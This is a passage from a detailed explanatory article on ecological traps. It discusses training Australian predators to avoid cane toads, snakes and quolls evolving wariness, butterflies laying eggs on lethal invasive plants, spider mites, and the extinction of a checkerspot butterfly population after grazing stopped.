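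They also did not assign the sites at random, so the treated populations may have been in places where toads would have done more damage anyway. Toads' effects did vary across the region. Australian Wildlife Conservancy recorded a 73 percent decline in quolls across eight sites in the Artesian Range, though quolls later persisted at most of them, and it describes more drastic declines at Mornington and elsewhere in the southern and eastern Kimberley. Random assignment would have made a misleading comparison less likely, but with only seven populations, chance could still have strongly influenced the result. The goanna trial also compared only seven sites, three treated and four untreated, so its favourable result deserves some of the same caution.

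Indigo and colleagues conclude that only further work with captive animals could distinguish between these explanations. Given the result, they question the value of aversion training, at least in its current form, for conserving quoll populations.

### Toad-trained quolls and dingoes

Quolls that learn to avoid toads may still die of something else. In 2003, conservationists moved some northern quolls to two toad-free islands as insurance against extinction on the mainland. Jolly, Kelly and colleagues later brought quolls from one of the islands to Kakadu, where toads had been established for 13 years (*Out of the frying pan*, 2018). They trained 22 quolls to avoid toads and left seven without toad training for comparison. All 29 received some basic training to avoid predators, because their island had none.

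Toads killed almost all the untrained quolls within three days. The trained quolls lived longer, and the researchers recorded some mating, but dingoes killed many of them. According to Kakadu National Park's *Expansion of the 'Toad Smart' Quolls Project*, three trained quolls were still alive at the site after three weeks. Of the deaths they found evidence of, staff attributed six to dingoes and four to toads.

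Jolly and colleagues give several possible reasons. Dingoes already killed many quolls in Kakadu, and animals released into a new place are often easy prey. Frequent fires may have removed the vegetation that quolls hide in. The island population may also have lost its wariness of predators after generations without them. The toad training may have worked for most of these animals without giving them much chance of founding a population.

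A second release, in May 2017, went wrong in a different way. Park staff released nine trained quolls, and only two survived, both female. Staff believed toads had killed five of the other seven, and dingoes one. The training had therefore failed at its main purpose, and the park halted releases until someone could improve the method.

A population can still fail to recover when a few family lines survive. Indigo and colleagues cite work by Cremona, Crowther and Webb on a reintroduced predator population that did not recover because its mortality was high and its numbers were small. Colossal Foundation's *Returning the Northern Quoll to North Queensland* describes a newer project that selects quolls partly for resistance to the poison itself.

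### Order, coverage and renewal

In the successful trials, predators made a mistake they could survive before they met a toad that could kill them. The mistake also had to be similar enough to the later danger for the animal to connect the two. Ward-Fear (2016) compared goannas trained on sausages made with toad to others that had met live young toads in the wild. Both methods produced a short-term aversion, but only the live toads helped the lizards survive long term. The two trained quolls that died in O'Donnell's study had learned from a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams and then met large, moving ones. O'Donnell and colleagues suspect that the difference in size, sound and movement may have mattered, though the dose may also have been too weak to make the two quolls feel sick.

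Training also has to reach most of the population, including the animals most likely to die. In the Kimberley gorges, the crocodiles that toads killed were noticeably smaller than the average live crocodile, but large crocodiles sometimes drove smaller ones away from the baits. Ward-Fear and colleagues aimed for fewer than two crocodiles per bait station, partly to reduce this competition. Where crocodiles could move freely along the river, they kept taking baits for longer, probably because untrained animals kept arriving. The researchers therefore advise managers to continue baiting even if the number of baits eaten stays high. Spreading thousands of young toads across a landscape avoids some of these problems, because one large animal cannot easily keep the others away from all of them.

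Researchers disagree about how often the training needs repeating. Dave Garshelis, a bear specialist who used the method on black bears that raided army rations, told KALW (2024) that their aversion had faded after a year, and he expects the crocodiles to need training "over and over and over again". The crocodile study offers some support for this. When the team returned to one gorge in 2022, crocodiles again took most of the baits at first, so some had presumably forgotten. But they stopped sooner than in the first year, which suggests that retraining takes less effort than the original training. Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend several years of baiting after toads arrive, partly to train young crocodiles that missed the earlier rounds.

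They hope that predators will eventually learn from wild toads without human help. Once toads breed in an area, each new generation of predators can meet small ones first, so the goanna researchers think that even a single release of young toads may have lasting effects. The evidence from areas that toads invaded long ago is mixed. Lace monitors, another large goanna, are common at many such sites, but yellow-spotted monitors are still rare where toads live, even though they have had years to learn from small toads. Breeding toads may keep a surviving population wary but not be enough to bring back one that has collapsed.

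## Black snakes that evolved to refuse cane toads

Some predators have become warier of cane toads without any training. The best evidence comes from the red-bellied black snake, a fairly large venomous snake that eats mainly frogs. It has very little resistance to toad poison, and people reported massive declines in its numbers after toads arrived, but those reports are anecdotal and give no reliable death toll.

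For *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) caught 12 black snakes at two places in Queensland where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years, and 12 at two places in New South Wales that toads had not reached. After at least three weeks in captivity, they offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad, three days apart and in random order. They had cut out the toads' main poison glands so that a snake could eat a toad and survive.

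All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the 12 from toad-free places also ate the toad, and none of the 12 from Queensland did. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 70 such trials.

The researchers also tested resistance by timing snakes as they swam around a circular pool before and after a measured dose of toad poison. The dose slowed 28 snakes from toad-free places by an average of 29 percent. It slowed 13 snakes from places with toads significantly less, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, estimated from the reported test statistic. In his thesis, *Evolution and impact of invasive species*, Phillips calls the gain in resistance slight and the drop in toad-eating large, so preference had changed more than performance.

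### Could the snakes have learned?

A snake that had survived being poisoned by a toad might refuse the next one, and a snake that had eaten several small toads might have built up some tolerance. Phillips and Shine tested both possibilities on snakes from toad-free places.

For the learning test, the researchers offered 16 snakes three mice and three lizards each, the lizards being of a species the snakes had never met. They then gave each snake one more mouse or lizard, laced with about two-thirds of the dose that kills half of black snakes. That dose cuts a snake's ability to move by more than half for over a day. When the researchers repeated the original six meals, the snakes did not tend to avoid the type of prey that had poisoned them.

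For the tolerance test, ten snakes received four smaller doses of poison over a month and ten received water. Four weeks later, a test dose slowed the poisoned group by 42 percent and the water group by 24 percent. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and acquired resistance would have made the poisoned group slow down less than the water group.

Evolution is the main remaining explanation. Black snakes take about three years per generation, and toads had been in Australia for 67 years, so any genetic change took fewer than 23 generations. At the places where Phillips and Shine tested the snakes' preference, it took at most about 13 to 20 generations.

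The learning test used laced mice, however, and black snakes might learn from a real toad what they do not learn from a mouse. Garter snakes in North America can learn to avoid a prey animal after one poisoning, perhaps because they have long lived alongside toxic newts, a history black snakes lack. Phillips and Shine think it unlikely that real toads would make a difference. They also point out that the Queensland snakes may have evolved a new ability to learn from one bad meal rather than an inborn dislike of toads. Their experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

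### What a comparison of places leaves open

The Queensland snakes that researchers caught were the ones that had survived. If toads had already killed every snake willing to eat one, the remaining snakes would all refuse toads, even if refusal had no genetic basis. Each new generation would then lose its toad-eaters in the same way, and the population would never get better at avoiding toads.

The resistance results are some evidence that the snakes inherited their resistance. The snakes came from places where toads had been present for 5 to 60 years, and resistance was higher where toads had been present longer. If toads had killed the less resistant snakes but resistance were not inherited, the survivors would be about equally resistant after 5 years and after 60. The preference results show no such trend, because none of the exposed snakes ate a toad. To argue that preference is inherited,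 Phillips and Shine rely on the high heritability of diet in garter snakes and on the variation they saw among black snakes that had never met a toad. They did not measure heritability in black snakes.

Snakes in Queensland might also have been fussier than those in New South Wales before toads came. The two groups lived at least 410 kilometres apart, and the snakes in the preference trial came from only two places in each group. Following one population from before the invasion would have settled this, but nobody tested the Queensland snakes' tastes in the 1930s.

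A snake cannot swallow prey wider than its gape, so a small head for its size makes it less likely to swallow a toad big enough to kill it, even if its taste for toads is unchanged. Phillips and Shine (2004), in *Adapting to an invasive species*, measured specimens of four snake species collected over more than 80 years. In black snakes and green tree snakes, both vulnerable to toads, gape shrank and bodies grew longer with time since the toads arrived. Two species at low risk showed no consistent change. A general difference between regions is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would probably have affected the low-risk species too.

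Researchers observed selection within one population of death adders, another venomous snake. According to *Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact*, toads killed 48 percent of the adders studied, and longer monitoring suggested that the population had fallen by more than 89 percent. Adders that had refused toads in the laboratory survived much better in the wild, as did small adders with relatively small heads. Resistance to the poison made little difference. If black snakes went through something similar, refusal probably did more than resistance to save them. The adder results also indicate how many animals a population may lose during such selection.

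The toads have changed as well. Phillips found that they become smaller and less poisonous the longer they have lived in an area, which may explain some of the fall in danger to snakes.

### Quolls that are born wary

Most northern quoll populations collapse soon after toads arrive, but a few in Queensland have lived with toads for 70 years or more. Kelly and Phillips (2017), in *Get smart*, showed toads to quolls from these populations and from toad-free areas. The Queensland quolls spent less time investigating toads than ordinary prey, and they did not attack the toads. The quolls from toad-free areas varied in their responses, and many attacked.

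To find out whether quolls inherit this wariness, the same researchers bred both kinds in captivity and raised the young under identical conditions. Among the 107 offspring, about a third of those with Queensland parents ate a toad leg too small to kill them, compared with 60 percent of those with Northern Territory parents (University of Melbourne's Pursuit, 2018). Because none of the young had lived among toads, this is stronger evidence of inheritance than the comparison of wild black snakes. The result also shows that 80 years of selection had not removed the old preference from the Queensland quolls.

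Hybrids were as wary as quolls with two Queensland parents. In *Targeted gene flow and rapid adaptation in an endangered marsupial* (2019), Kelly and Phillips suggest that the trait may be dominant, meaning that a copy of the gene from one parent is enough. A wary quoll could then still carry the old version of the gene and pass it on to its young.

Selection can only favour traits that some animals already have, and some quolls and black snakes were wary of toads before toads reached them. Of the young quolls from the Northern Territory, 40 percent refused the toad leg, and half of the black snakes from toad-free places refused the toad. If every quoll had attacked toads, a population would have needed a lucky mutation in the short time before it disappeared. Many quoll populations with some wary animals died out anyway, perhaps because they were too small or because too little of the wariness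 was heritable.

### Moving the wary animals

Conservationists could add to that raw material by moving wary quolls into populations that toads have not reached. Biologists call this targeted gene flow. It carries a risk of outbreeding depression, in which the offspring of distant populations do worse than either parent. Newcomers can also swamp the local population's genes. Using a model in *How many and when?* (2019), Kelly and Phillips found that any introduction did better than none. If managers chose the number of animals and the timing well, they could often keep nearly all of the local genome while making extinction less likely.

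In a less encouraging field trial, the researchers released 54 quolls, including hybrids, in May 2017 on Indian Island near Darwin, where toads were already living. By the following April only about 16 were left, according to Scientific American's *Speeding Up Evolution to Save an Australian Marsupial from Toxic Toads*. Toads killed some, and *No outbreeding depression in a trial of targeted gene flow* (2020) also lists fire, a cyclone, predators and poor breeding among the causes of the decline.

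The share of DNA from the wary stock rose from 29.4 percent in the released animals to 40.2 percent in the first generation born on the island. Selection by toads would raise the share, but with so few parents the rise could be luck. Hybrids also showed some signs of being more vigorous than pure-bred quolls, which could have raised the share even without toads.

The team had given every quoll taste-aversion training before release so that the animals would live long enough to breed. This made sense for the quolls, but it probably weakened the selection the trial was meant to reveal.

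### How training can slow genetic change

*Effects of learning and adaptation on population viability* (Indigo and colleagues, 2021) models a quoll population that can become safer from toads through both evolution and learning. Each simulated quoll is born with a tendency to attack toads, which its young partly inherit. People can also train quolls to avoid toads, and trained mothers can teach their young.

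Indigo's *Safeguarding the northern quoll* (2020) describes an earlier version of the model in more detail. The simulated habitat had room for 100 quolls, and 38 percent were wary from the start, matching the estimated share of wild quolls that would refuse a toad sausage. Indigo varied how many of the others were trained, how many young the mothers taught, and how heritable wariness was. Each combination was run 200 times, with each run simulating 50 years. If mothers taught none of their young, training did nothing to prevent extinction, even when it worked on every quoll.

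In the 2021 model, training lowered the risk of extinction only if the heritability of inborn wariness was below 20 percent and trained mothers taught more than 70 percent of their young. Under those conditions, training also slowed genetic change.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 young quolls are about to meet toads. Forty are born wary and 60 are born ready to attack, and toads kill five out of six untrained attackers.

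1. Without any teaching, 50 of the 60 attackers die. The 50 quolls left to breed are 40 wary ones and 10 attackers, so 80 percent of the parents were born wary.
2. Now suppose that 48 of the 60 attackers have learned to leave toads alone. Only 10 of the 12 untaught attackers die, and 90 quolls survive.
3. Just 44 percent of these parents were born wary. The other 56 percent still carry the old preference, and they breed as successfully as the wary ones.
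4. Their young inherit some of that preference. Those whose mothers teach them survive in turn and pass it on again, so selection acts only on the young that miss the lesson.

If heritability is 10 percent, roughly a tenth of the change among the parents reaches the next generation. Without teaching, half the population dies and the share born wary rises from 40 to about 44 percent. With teaching, a tenth of the population dies and the share rises by less than half a percentage point.

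The example also suggests why training helped only when heritability was low. At a heritability of 50 percent, the untaught population would go from 40 to about 60 percent wary in one generation, and selection might then save it without training. At 10 percent, the untaught population could easily die out before selection made enough quolls wary, and training gives it more time to evolve.

Teaching has to be reliable because losses compound over generations. If mothers teach half their young, only one in eight of a trained quoll's great-grandchildren will learn the lesson through an unbroken line of mothers, compared with nearly three in four if mothers teach 90 percent. In the successful simulations, the lesson spread at first, then became less common as inborn wariness took over. Teaching kept the population alive until this slower genetic change was complete.

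Real quolls may not meet these conditions. Indigo notes that young quolls spend long periods foraging with their mothers and may copy what they eat, but there is much less evidence that young animals learn from others what *not* to eat. The aversion may also wear off, as it seems to have done in the Kimberley, so a trained mother might forget it before she has young to teach. Nobody has precisely measured how heritable wariness is in quolls. Indigo guesses 10 to 30 percent, based on other kinds of behaviour, and that range spans the model's 20 percent limit.

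Very reliable teaching creates a different problem. Indigo and colleagues also built a simpler mathematical model, in which selection for inborn wariness weakened as mothers taught more of their young, and genetic adaptation stopped above a critical rate of teaching. That rate depended on how well teaching protected a quoll compared with inborn wariness. A population above it could live among toads for as long as mothers kept teaching, but many quolls would still be born ready to attack toads.

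## White butterflies that still lay eggs on plants that kill their young

Experience may also help a harmful inborn preference persist in *Pieris macdunnoughii*, a white butterfly of the Rocky Mountains. Females lay some of their eggs on field pennycress, a Eurasian mustard that probably reached the Gunnison Basin in Colorado with miners and ranchers between 1850 and 1880. No caterpillar raised on pennycress, in the laboratory or in the field, has lived past the pupal stage.

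The butterfly effectively has one generation a year, so it has had up to about 150 generations to change. But pennycress grows in patches, and nobody knows when it became common. It was abundant by the 1970s, when biologists first described the mistake. They have seen no major shift in the females' preference since.

Female white butterflies recognise mustards partly by their glucosinolates, defensive compounds that their caterpillars can usually cope with. Pennycress contains a large amount of one called sinigrin, which encourages females to lay. Steward, Fisher and Boggs (2019), in *Pre- and post-ingestive defenses affect larval feeding on a lethal invasive host*, put newly hatched caterpillars on single leaves for six hours. By the end, 71 percent of those on pennycress were alive and had eaten something, compared with 86 percent of those on heartleaf bittercress, a common native food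 plant. Starvation was a main cause of death on pennycress. When the researchers painted sinigrin on native leaves, the caterpillars ate more slowly and fewer survived, so the compound that attracts females also seems to help starve their young.

### Enough variation, but weak selection

The females might lack the heritable variation in plant preference that selection needs. Steward, Epanchin-Niell and Boggs (2022), in *Novel host unmasks heritable variation in plant preference within an insect population*, tested this near the mountain settlement of Gothic. In 1997, 2006 and 2015 they caught wild females and bred two further generations from them. They counted how many eggs each of more than 600 females laid on pennycress and on bittercress in a small cage.

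Females differed widely in how readily they laid eggs on pennycress, and some of the difference was heritable. In the trials with whole plants and cut stems, genes on the sex chromosome accounted for about 9 percent of the variation and other genes for about 5 percent. The large share on the sex chromosome surprised the researchers. In principle it should speed up evolution, because a female butterfly has only one copy of that chromosome, which she gets from her father, and so has no second copy to mask a gene for avoiding pennycress.

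In the 2015 trials, the team replaced the plants with filter paper soaked in leaf extracts. Wild females laid 47 percent of their eggs on the pennycress extract, and the heritability of this preference was close to zero. The extracts contained most of the plants' glucosinolates, though at lower concentrations than in fresh leaves. The inherited differences between females therefore probably involve some other feature of the living plant, such as its moisture, its structure or another chemical.

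Steward and her colleagues find it puzzling that the butterflies have not come to avoid pennycress more, since the plant is lethal to their young and there is heritable variation in avoidance. Pennycress kills the caterpillars that hatch on it but does much less damage to the population as a whole. It grows mainly on disturbed ground such as roadsides and trailheads, and females offered real plants laid most of their eggs on bittercress. In an earlier model of the area, which Steward and her colleagues cite, pennycress reduced the population's fitness by about 3 percent. The butterflies also seem to have stayed numerous in places with pennycress.

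A rough calculation suggests how slowly a preference might change under those conditions. Suppose pennycress reduces the number of surviving young by 3 percent on average, and that this loss varies between females by about the same amount. The average preference of parents, weighted by surviving young, would then differ from that of their whole generation by at most about 0.03 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.14, the next generation would shift by about 0.004 standard deviations, which adds up to roughly 0.2 over 45 years. The true figure is probably lower, because males carry genes for the preference but never lay eggs. The trials each included 36 to 104 wild females and used different materials in different years, so they could easily have missed a change that small.

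### What experience with native plants does

If females recognise pennycress by the same cues as their native food plants, a female that avoided it might also pass over plants on which her caterpillars would thrive. Selection would then work against avoidance as well as for it. Steward's dissertation, *The Persistent Maladaptation of Pieris macdunnoughii*, examined this trade-off and found that a female's liking for pennycress was unlikely to be tied to her liking for native plants with similar chemistry, so the butterflies could probably evolve to avoid pennycress and still use the native plants.

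The dissertation points instead to flexible behaviour, which *Experience may outweigh cue similarity in maintaining a persistent host‐plant‐based evolutionary trap* (Steward and Boggs, 2020) investigated in more detail. Females that had already laid eggs on native plants became less inclined to lay on pennycress. A female apparently just becomes more likely to choose the kind of plant she has used before, which is usually safe where native mustards are common. She doesn't learn this from her mistakes, because, like a frog, she never sees what happens to her young.

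This experience could weaken selection, as teaching does in the quoll model. A female born with a strong preference for pennycress may start laying on bittercress and keep doing so, and her surviving daughters inherit the preference.

The breeding trials only weakly support the explanation that inexperience leads females to lay more of their eggs on pennycress. Wild females had probably laid eggs before, while their laboratory-raised daughters and granddaughters had not. In 1997, wild females laid about 14 percent of their eggs on pennycress, their daughters 17 percent and their granddaughters 43 percent. The daughters were as inexperienced as the granddaughters but behaved much like the wild females. The granddaughters' pennycress was also grown from seed in potting soil, while the earlier plants came from the field. In 2006 the shares were 22, 30 and 31 percent, a smaller rise that fits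 the explanation better.

Other explanations are possible. Butterflies from places without pennycress may keep bringing in genes that have not been under selection to avoid the plant. Genes for avoiding it might have harmful side effects unrelated to food, or selection may have been too weak to overcome chance.

### Selection on the caterpillars

Ravikanthachari, Steward and Boggs (2024), in *Patterns of genetic variation and local adaptation of a native herbivore*, sequenced whole genomes to look for signs of adaptation to pennycress. Butterflies from places with and without pennycress belonged to a single, well-mixed population with little genetic variation. Some gene variants were more common in one kind of habitat than in the other, which suggests that selection was strong enough to maintain local differences despite the mixing. The researchers concluded that selection was acting on the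 caterpillars' ability to feed on pennycress rather than on the females' ability to avoid it.

A population can therefore keep making a bad choice while evolving to reduce the harm from it. If caterpillars became able to live on pennycress, the deaths would stop, and so would any selection against laying eggs there. The females would have the same preference, but it would no longer be harmful. It could become harmful again if another mustard arrived with the same attractive chemistry and a different poison.

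In *P. macdunnoughii* this process has not gone far. The genome study found signs of selection, but these don't show that caterpillars can survive on pennycress. In the earlier feeding trials, caterpillars from Gothic ate no more pennycress than those from a site 4.5 kilometres away where the plant did not grow. The genetic change may be too small to show up in a trial that lasted a few hours, or the two groups may have been too closely related to differ much.

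It is also unclear how selection can favour caterpillars that feed better on pennycress when none survive on it. Perhaps a caterpillar that eats a little pennycress lives long enough to crawl to a native plant, since the two sometimes grow side by side.

Experience may help explain why selection acts on the young and not their mothers. An experienced female may avoid pennycress whatever her inborn preference, so her genes for that preference make less difference to her success. A newly hatched caterpillar can hardly move, so it has to try to eat the plant it hatches on.

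### Two butterflies on garlic mustard

Garlic mustard, a European plant first recorded in North America in the nineteenth century, is a similar trap for two related butterflies in the east of the continent. The plant also harms at least one less closely related native butterfly, as Thiemann and Cipollini (2025) report in *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap*.

*Escaping an evolutionary trap* (Keeler and Chew, 2008) compared *Pieris oleracea* butterflies from Lenox, Massachusetts, where garlic mustard had been present for perhaps 60 to 100 generations, with others from three places in Vermont where it was absent. This species has two generations a year. *Biogeography and phenology of oviposition preference and larval performance of Pieris virginiensis* (Augustine and Kingsolver, 2017) made the same sort of comparison for the West Virginia white, which has one generation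 a year. Its West Virginia populations had lived with garlic mustard for up to 84 generations, while those in North Carolina had not yet encountered it.

Both teams let females choose between garlic mustard and toothwort, a native spring plant. The survival figures for *P. oleracea* cover hatching to the pupal stage, but those for *P. virginiensis* stop at the third of five caterpillar stages, so the figures can be compared within each species but not between the two.

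| Population | Eggs laid on garlic mustard | Caterpillars surviving on garlic mustard | Caterpillars surviving on usual food plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P. oleracea*, Vermont (unexposed) | 41% | 7% | 90% |
| *P. oleracea*, Massachusetts (exposed) | 74% | 17% | 81% |
| *P. virginiensis*, North Carolina (unexposed) | 71% | 2% | 50% |
| *P. virginiensis*, West Virginia (exposed) | 68% | 2% | 77% |

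The *P. oleracea* figures come from the first generation of the year. In the second generation, only one caterpillar from either area survived on garlic mustard.

Keeler and Chew had expected females from Massachusetts to avoid garlic mustard, or their caterpillars to do better on it. The caterpillars did seem to do better, though the difference was not quite statistically significant, and the survivors developed slowly and weighed about a third less than normal. But the females preferred garlic mustard much more strongly than Vermont females did. Keeler and Chew think the butterfly may be adding the plant to its diet and could eventually escape the trap that way. Another white butterfly, the cabbage white, which comes from Europe like the plant, feeds on it successfully.

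For now, the harm from the stronger preference probably outweighs the benefit of improved survival. If Massachusetts females divided their eggs as they did in the trial, and their caterpillars survived at the laboratory rates, about 33 of every 100 caterpillars would become pupae. If the females had the Vermont preference instead and caterpillar survival stayed the same, about 54 would. Preferring garlic mustard could still help where the plant has crowded out toothwort and left females few other places to lay.

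The difference in preference may not be genetic. Most of the females were wild-caught, and those from Massachusetts might have become used to garlic mustard by laying eggs on it. The study compared only one exposed area with one unexposed area, and its preference analysis included only 24 females. It shows a difference between the areas, but not that selection by garlic mustard caused it.

*P. virginiensis* shows no sign of having adapted. Females preferred garlic mustard about equally whether or not their ancestors had lived with it. Only four of 214 caterpillars from North Carolina and one of 62 from West Virginia reached the third stage on the plant, and all five were very small.

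Both species had had a broadly similar number of generations to adapt, so time alone does not explain the contrast between them. Their initial tolerance of garlic mustard may matter more. Some *P. oleracea* caterpillars from Vermont pupated on the plant although their ancestors had probably never encountered it, so that species already had some tolerance on which selection could act, while *P. virginiensis* had hardly any.

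The trap also gets worse for *P. virginiensis* towards the end of its flight season, when toothwort begins to wither but garlic mustard is still growing. In West Virginia, females caught after 15 May laid 97 percent of their eggs on garlic mustard, and only 37 percent of them laid any eggs, compared with 75 percent of those caught earlier. Augustine and Kingsolver suspect that the females notice the toothwort's decline and switch to the plant that looks healthier. They suggest that selection might favour butterflies that emerge earlier in spring, when more toothwort is available. Emerging earlier would reduce the number of eggs laid on garlic mustard without changing how females choose, but it would also expose the butterflies to worse weather.

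### Spider mites that kept choosing cucumber

Selection in the wild is often weak and hard to measure, so a laboratory experiment can test more directly whether a preference can change. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred two-spotted spider mites, a common greenhouse pest, under selection about as strong as they could make it. The mites came from a stock that had lived on tomato plants but tended to go to cucumber when given a choice.

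The researchers set up 12 mite populations. In each generation, they placed 100 females from each population on a small strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. After 24 hours, they kept only the mites on the plant assigned to their population and let them breed, always on tomato. The assigned plant was tomato for four populations, cucumber for another four, and alternated each generation for the rest.

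Even when only the mites that chose tomato could breed, ten generations had no clear effect, and their descendants still chose cucumber about as often as before.

The mites' performance did change. At the start, females produced about as many surviving young on cucumber as on tomato. By the end they did better on tomato, which made their choice of cucumber an ecological trap, but this was mainly because they had become worse at living on cucumber. Mortier and Bonte think chance genetic changes in small populations caused the decline, while living constantly on tomato kept up the mites' performance there. The original stock, which had not been through the selection, changed in the same direction.

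The most likely reason the preference did not evolve is that the mites had little genetic variation in it. Each generation had few parents, and earlier selection or chance may have removed most of the variation. In the Rocky Mountain butterflies, by contrast, the preference varies and is partly heritable, but selection to change it is weak.

The mites' choice was not completely fixed, however. Those that grew up on cucumber were more likely to choose it than those that grew up on tomato. Mortier and Bonte note that such early experience can weaken a trap, much as it did for the simulated birds that preferred the kind of habitat they had hatched in. The trap could weaken without any change in the inherited preference, but the population would still lose young on the worse plant in the meantime.

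## Edith's checkerspot, which adapted quickly and died out

Unlike the spider mites, a Nevada population of Edith's checkerspot, another butterfly, switched its preference completely to a better food plant within a few decades. It died out when that plant became unusable.

*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes the history of this population. It lived around the edges of Schneider's Meadow, a damp pasture on a family ranch in Carson City. Edith's checkerspots have one generation a year and seldom fly far, and the scrub and forest around the meadow kept this population isolated. Its traditional food plant was blue-eyed Mary, a small native annual that was most common in the dry sagebrush at the meadow's edge. Cattle ranching brought in narrow-leaved plantain, a European weed, probably more than 100 years ago.

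### Why plantain was the better plant

Blue-eyed Mary is short-lived, which limits the time the butterflies' young have to develop. The eggs take about two weeks to hatch, and the caterpillars must feed for another two weeks before they are big enough to go dormant until the next spring. A female that feeds for longer as a caterpillar can lay more eggs, but she lays them later, when the plants are closer to dying. Checkerspots that live on short-lived plants have evolved to lay many eggs late, and many of their young routinely starve.

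Plantain stays green for as long as the caterpillars need it. The caterpillars grew about 18 percent more slowly on plantain than on the other plant, but more of them survived. In the 1980s, researchers placed eggs or newly hatched caterpillars on both plants in the meadow and recorded how many family groups had survivors.

| Year | Period covered | Groups surviving on blue-eyed Mary | Groups surviving on plantain |
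|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Egg-laying to second caterpillar stage | 33% | 70% |
| 1982 | Egg-laying to second caterpillar stage | 17% | 55% |
| 1985 | First ten days after hatching | 62% | 84% |
| 1986 | Egg-laying to second caterpillar stage | 29% | 80% |

The caterpillars could survive on plantain without first adapting to it. Researchers brought in caterpillars from a population that had never encountered the plant, and these survived on it as well as the local ones did. No females from such populations preferred plantain, but about a fifth accepted both plants equally. The butterflies at Schneider's Meadow could therefore have started using plantain as soon as it arrived, and selection would then have favoured the females that chose it most readily.

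### How the preference changed

To test a female's preference, Singer offered her the two plants in turn. Singer counted a plant as accepted if she curled her abdomen and extended her egg-laying organ for three seconds, and then stopped her from laying. If she accepted plantain and then refused blue-eyed Mary, Singer recorded her as preferring plantain.

About 7 percent of females preferred plantain in 1982, and about half did in 1990. In 2005 and 2007, every female tested preferred it. The preference was highly heritable, at about 0.9. If preference follows a bell curve, its average shifted by roughly 0.18 standard deviations per generation between 1982 and 1990, more than 40 times the rough estimate for the white butterflies on pennycress.

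Singer knew which year it was when testing the butterflies, so expectations could have influenced the results. But other evidence supports them. In the laboratory, researchers raised the offspring of females caught in 1983 and 1990, feeding both groups on blue-eyed Mary, and the 1990 group was significantly more inclined towards plantain. Wild females also changed where they laid their eggs. From a partial search in 2002, the researchers estimated that there were 1,576 caterpillar webs on plantain. They searched everywhere that webs might have been on blue-eyed Mary and found three.

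### How the trap closed

While the change was still under way, Singer and Parmesan warned in a 1993 *Nature* paper with Chris Thomas that the butterflies might come to depend on how people managed the land. This was risky, they wrote, because "human cultural evolution can be even faster than the rapid genetic adaptation" of the insects.

In late 2005, after Harry Schneider died, the meadow changed hands and cattle grazing stopped. Grass grew up around the plantain. Taller plants had surrounded fewer than a tenth of the plantains before grazing stopped, but 96 percent by March 2007. Blue-eyed Mary grew in drier ground, and only about a tenth of its plants were overgrown.

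Edith's checkerspots need warmth, and their caterpillars bask on bare ground beside their food plants. In May 2015, Singer and Parmesan measured afternoon temperatures at the height where females lay eggs. Exposed plantains were 13.4 degrees Celsius warmer than the surrounding air and overgrown ones were 6.0 degrees warmer, so the grass cooled the egg sites by more than 7 degrees. It also made plantain harder for females and caterpillars to find.

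Searches in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 found no eggs, caterpillars or adults. The caterpillars' webs are conspicuous, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a surviving population. They are less certain about the cause, because nobody tracked how the last caterpillars died. Singer and Parmesan attribute the extinction to the grass partly because other warmth-loving butterflies have disappeared under similar conditions. In Britain, for example, the large blue died out after disease killed many of the rabbits that had kept the grass short.

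The females could have laid on blue-eyed Mary, which was still growing in warm, open places. A checkerspot that goes long enough without finding her preferred plant will accept her second choice. But some plantain still pushed up through the dead grass in May 2007, and females laid eggs on it. They were probably finding just enough poor plantain to keep them from switching.

Selection had little chance to bring back the old preference, because the population disappeared within two growing seasons after grazing ended and none of the females tested still preferred blue-eyed Mary. If grazing had stopped in 1990, when about half the females did not yet prefer plantain, many would probably have kept laying their eggs on blue-eyed Mary. As the population adapted to the grazed meadow, it lost most of the variation in preference that could have helped it when grazing stopped. A few females may still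 have preferred blue-eyed Mary, since the researchers tested only a sample and did not measure genetic variation directly.

Biologists have speculated that evolutionary rescue may use up variation in the same way, but this is hard to demonstrate. *Evolutionary Rescue of an Environmental Pseudomonas otitidis in Response to Anthropogenic Perturbation* describes a bacterium that survived when its lagoon dried out in 2011, but that researchers could not find after the lagoon dried out again in 2015. They did not know whether it had lost variation in between.

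### Whether this was an ecological trap

Singer and Parmesan say the case fits no published definition of an ecological or evolutionary trap, and call it an "eco-evolutionary trap". In the usual account of a trap, the new option is harmful from the start, but plantain was better than the native plant for decades, and evolution made the population depend on it.

But the last two years look more like an ordinary trap. People had suddenly changed the meadow, and the females were still following a preference that had served them well, although a better plant was probably available nearby. Only the way they had acquired that preference was new. Even this part is unproven by Robertson and Hutto's standards, because nobody compared survival on the two plants after the grass grew.

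### Whether slower evolution would have saved the population

Singer and Parmesan think the population would probably have survived if it had kept using both plants. It would not necessarily have been safer if it had never adopted plantain. In January 1988, record cold came without the usual snow cover, and the temperature fell to −25°C in a nearby town. Researchers found four groups of caterpillars in 20,000 square metres that year, compared with 34 groups in 70 square metres in 1982.

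The survivors were in a small, sheltered, south-facing area where plantain grew but blue-eyed Mary did not, so a population that relied entirely on blue-eyed Mary might have died out 20 years earlier. Singer and Parmesan do not claim that plantain definitely saved the population, because the adults of 1988 might have survived the winter as caterpillars on blue-eyed Mary, then flown to the sheltered area to feed on nectar.

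The old preference survived the frost, since butterflies were laying eggs on blue-eyed Mary again by 1990. Selection removed it later, under good conditions, because females who chose plantain tended to have more surviving young in an ordinary year than those who chose blue-eyed Mary. Keeping blue-eyed Mary as a fallback would have helped the population only after grazing stopped, and selection could not favour it in advance.

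### Checkerspots that kept an alternative

At Rabbit Meadow in California, a similar change of diet did not wipe out the whole population. Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, describe how loggers cleared patches of forest there from about 1967. The butterflies' usual food, a lousewort that draws nourishment from tree roots, died in the clearings. Fires after the logging made a relative of blue-eyed Mary live longer, so caterpillars could survive on it. By the mid-1980s, checkerspots had colonised all the larger clearings, and their preference was shifting towards the new plant.

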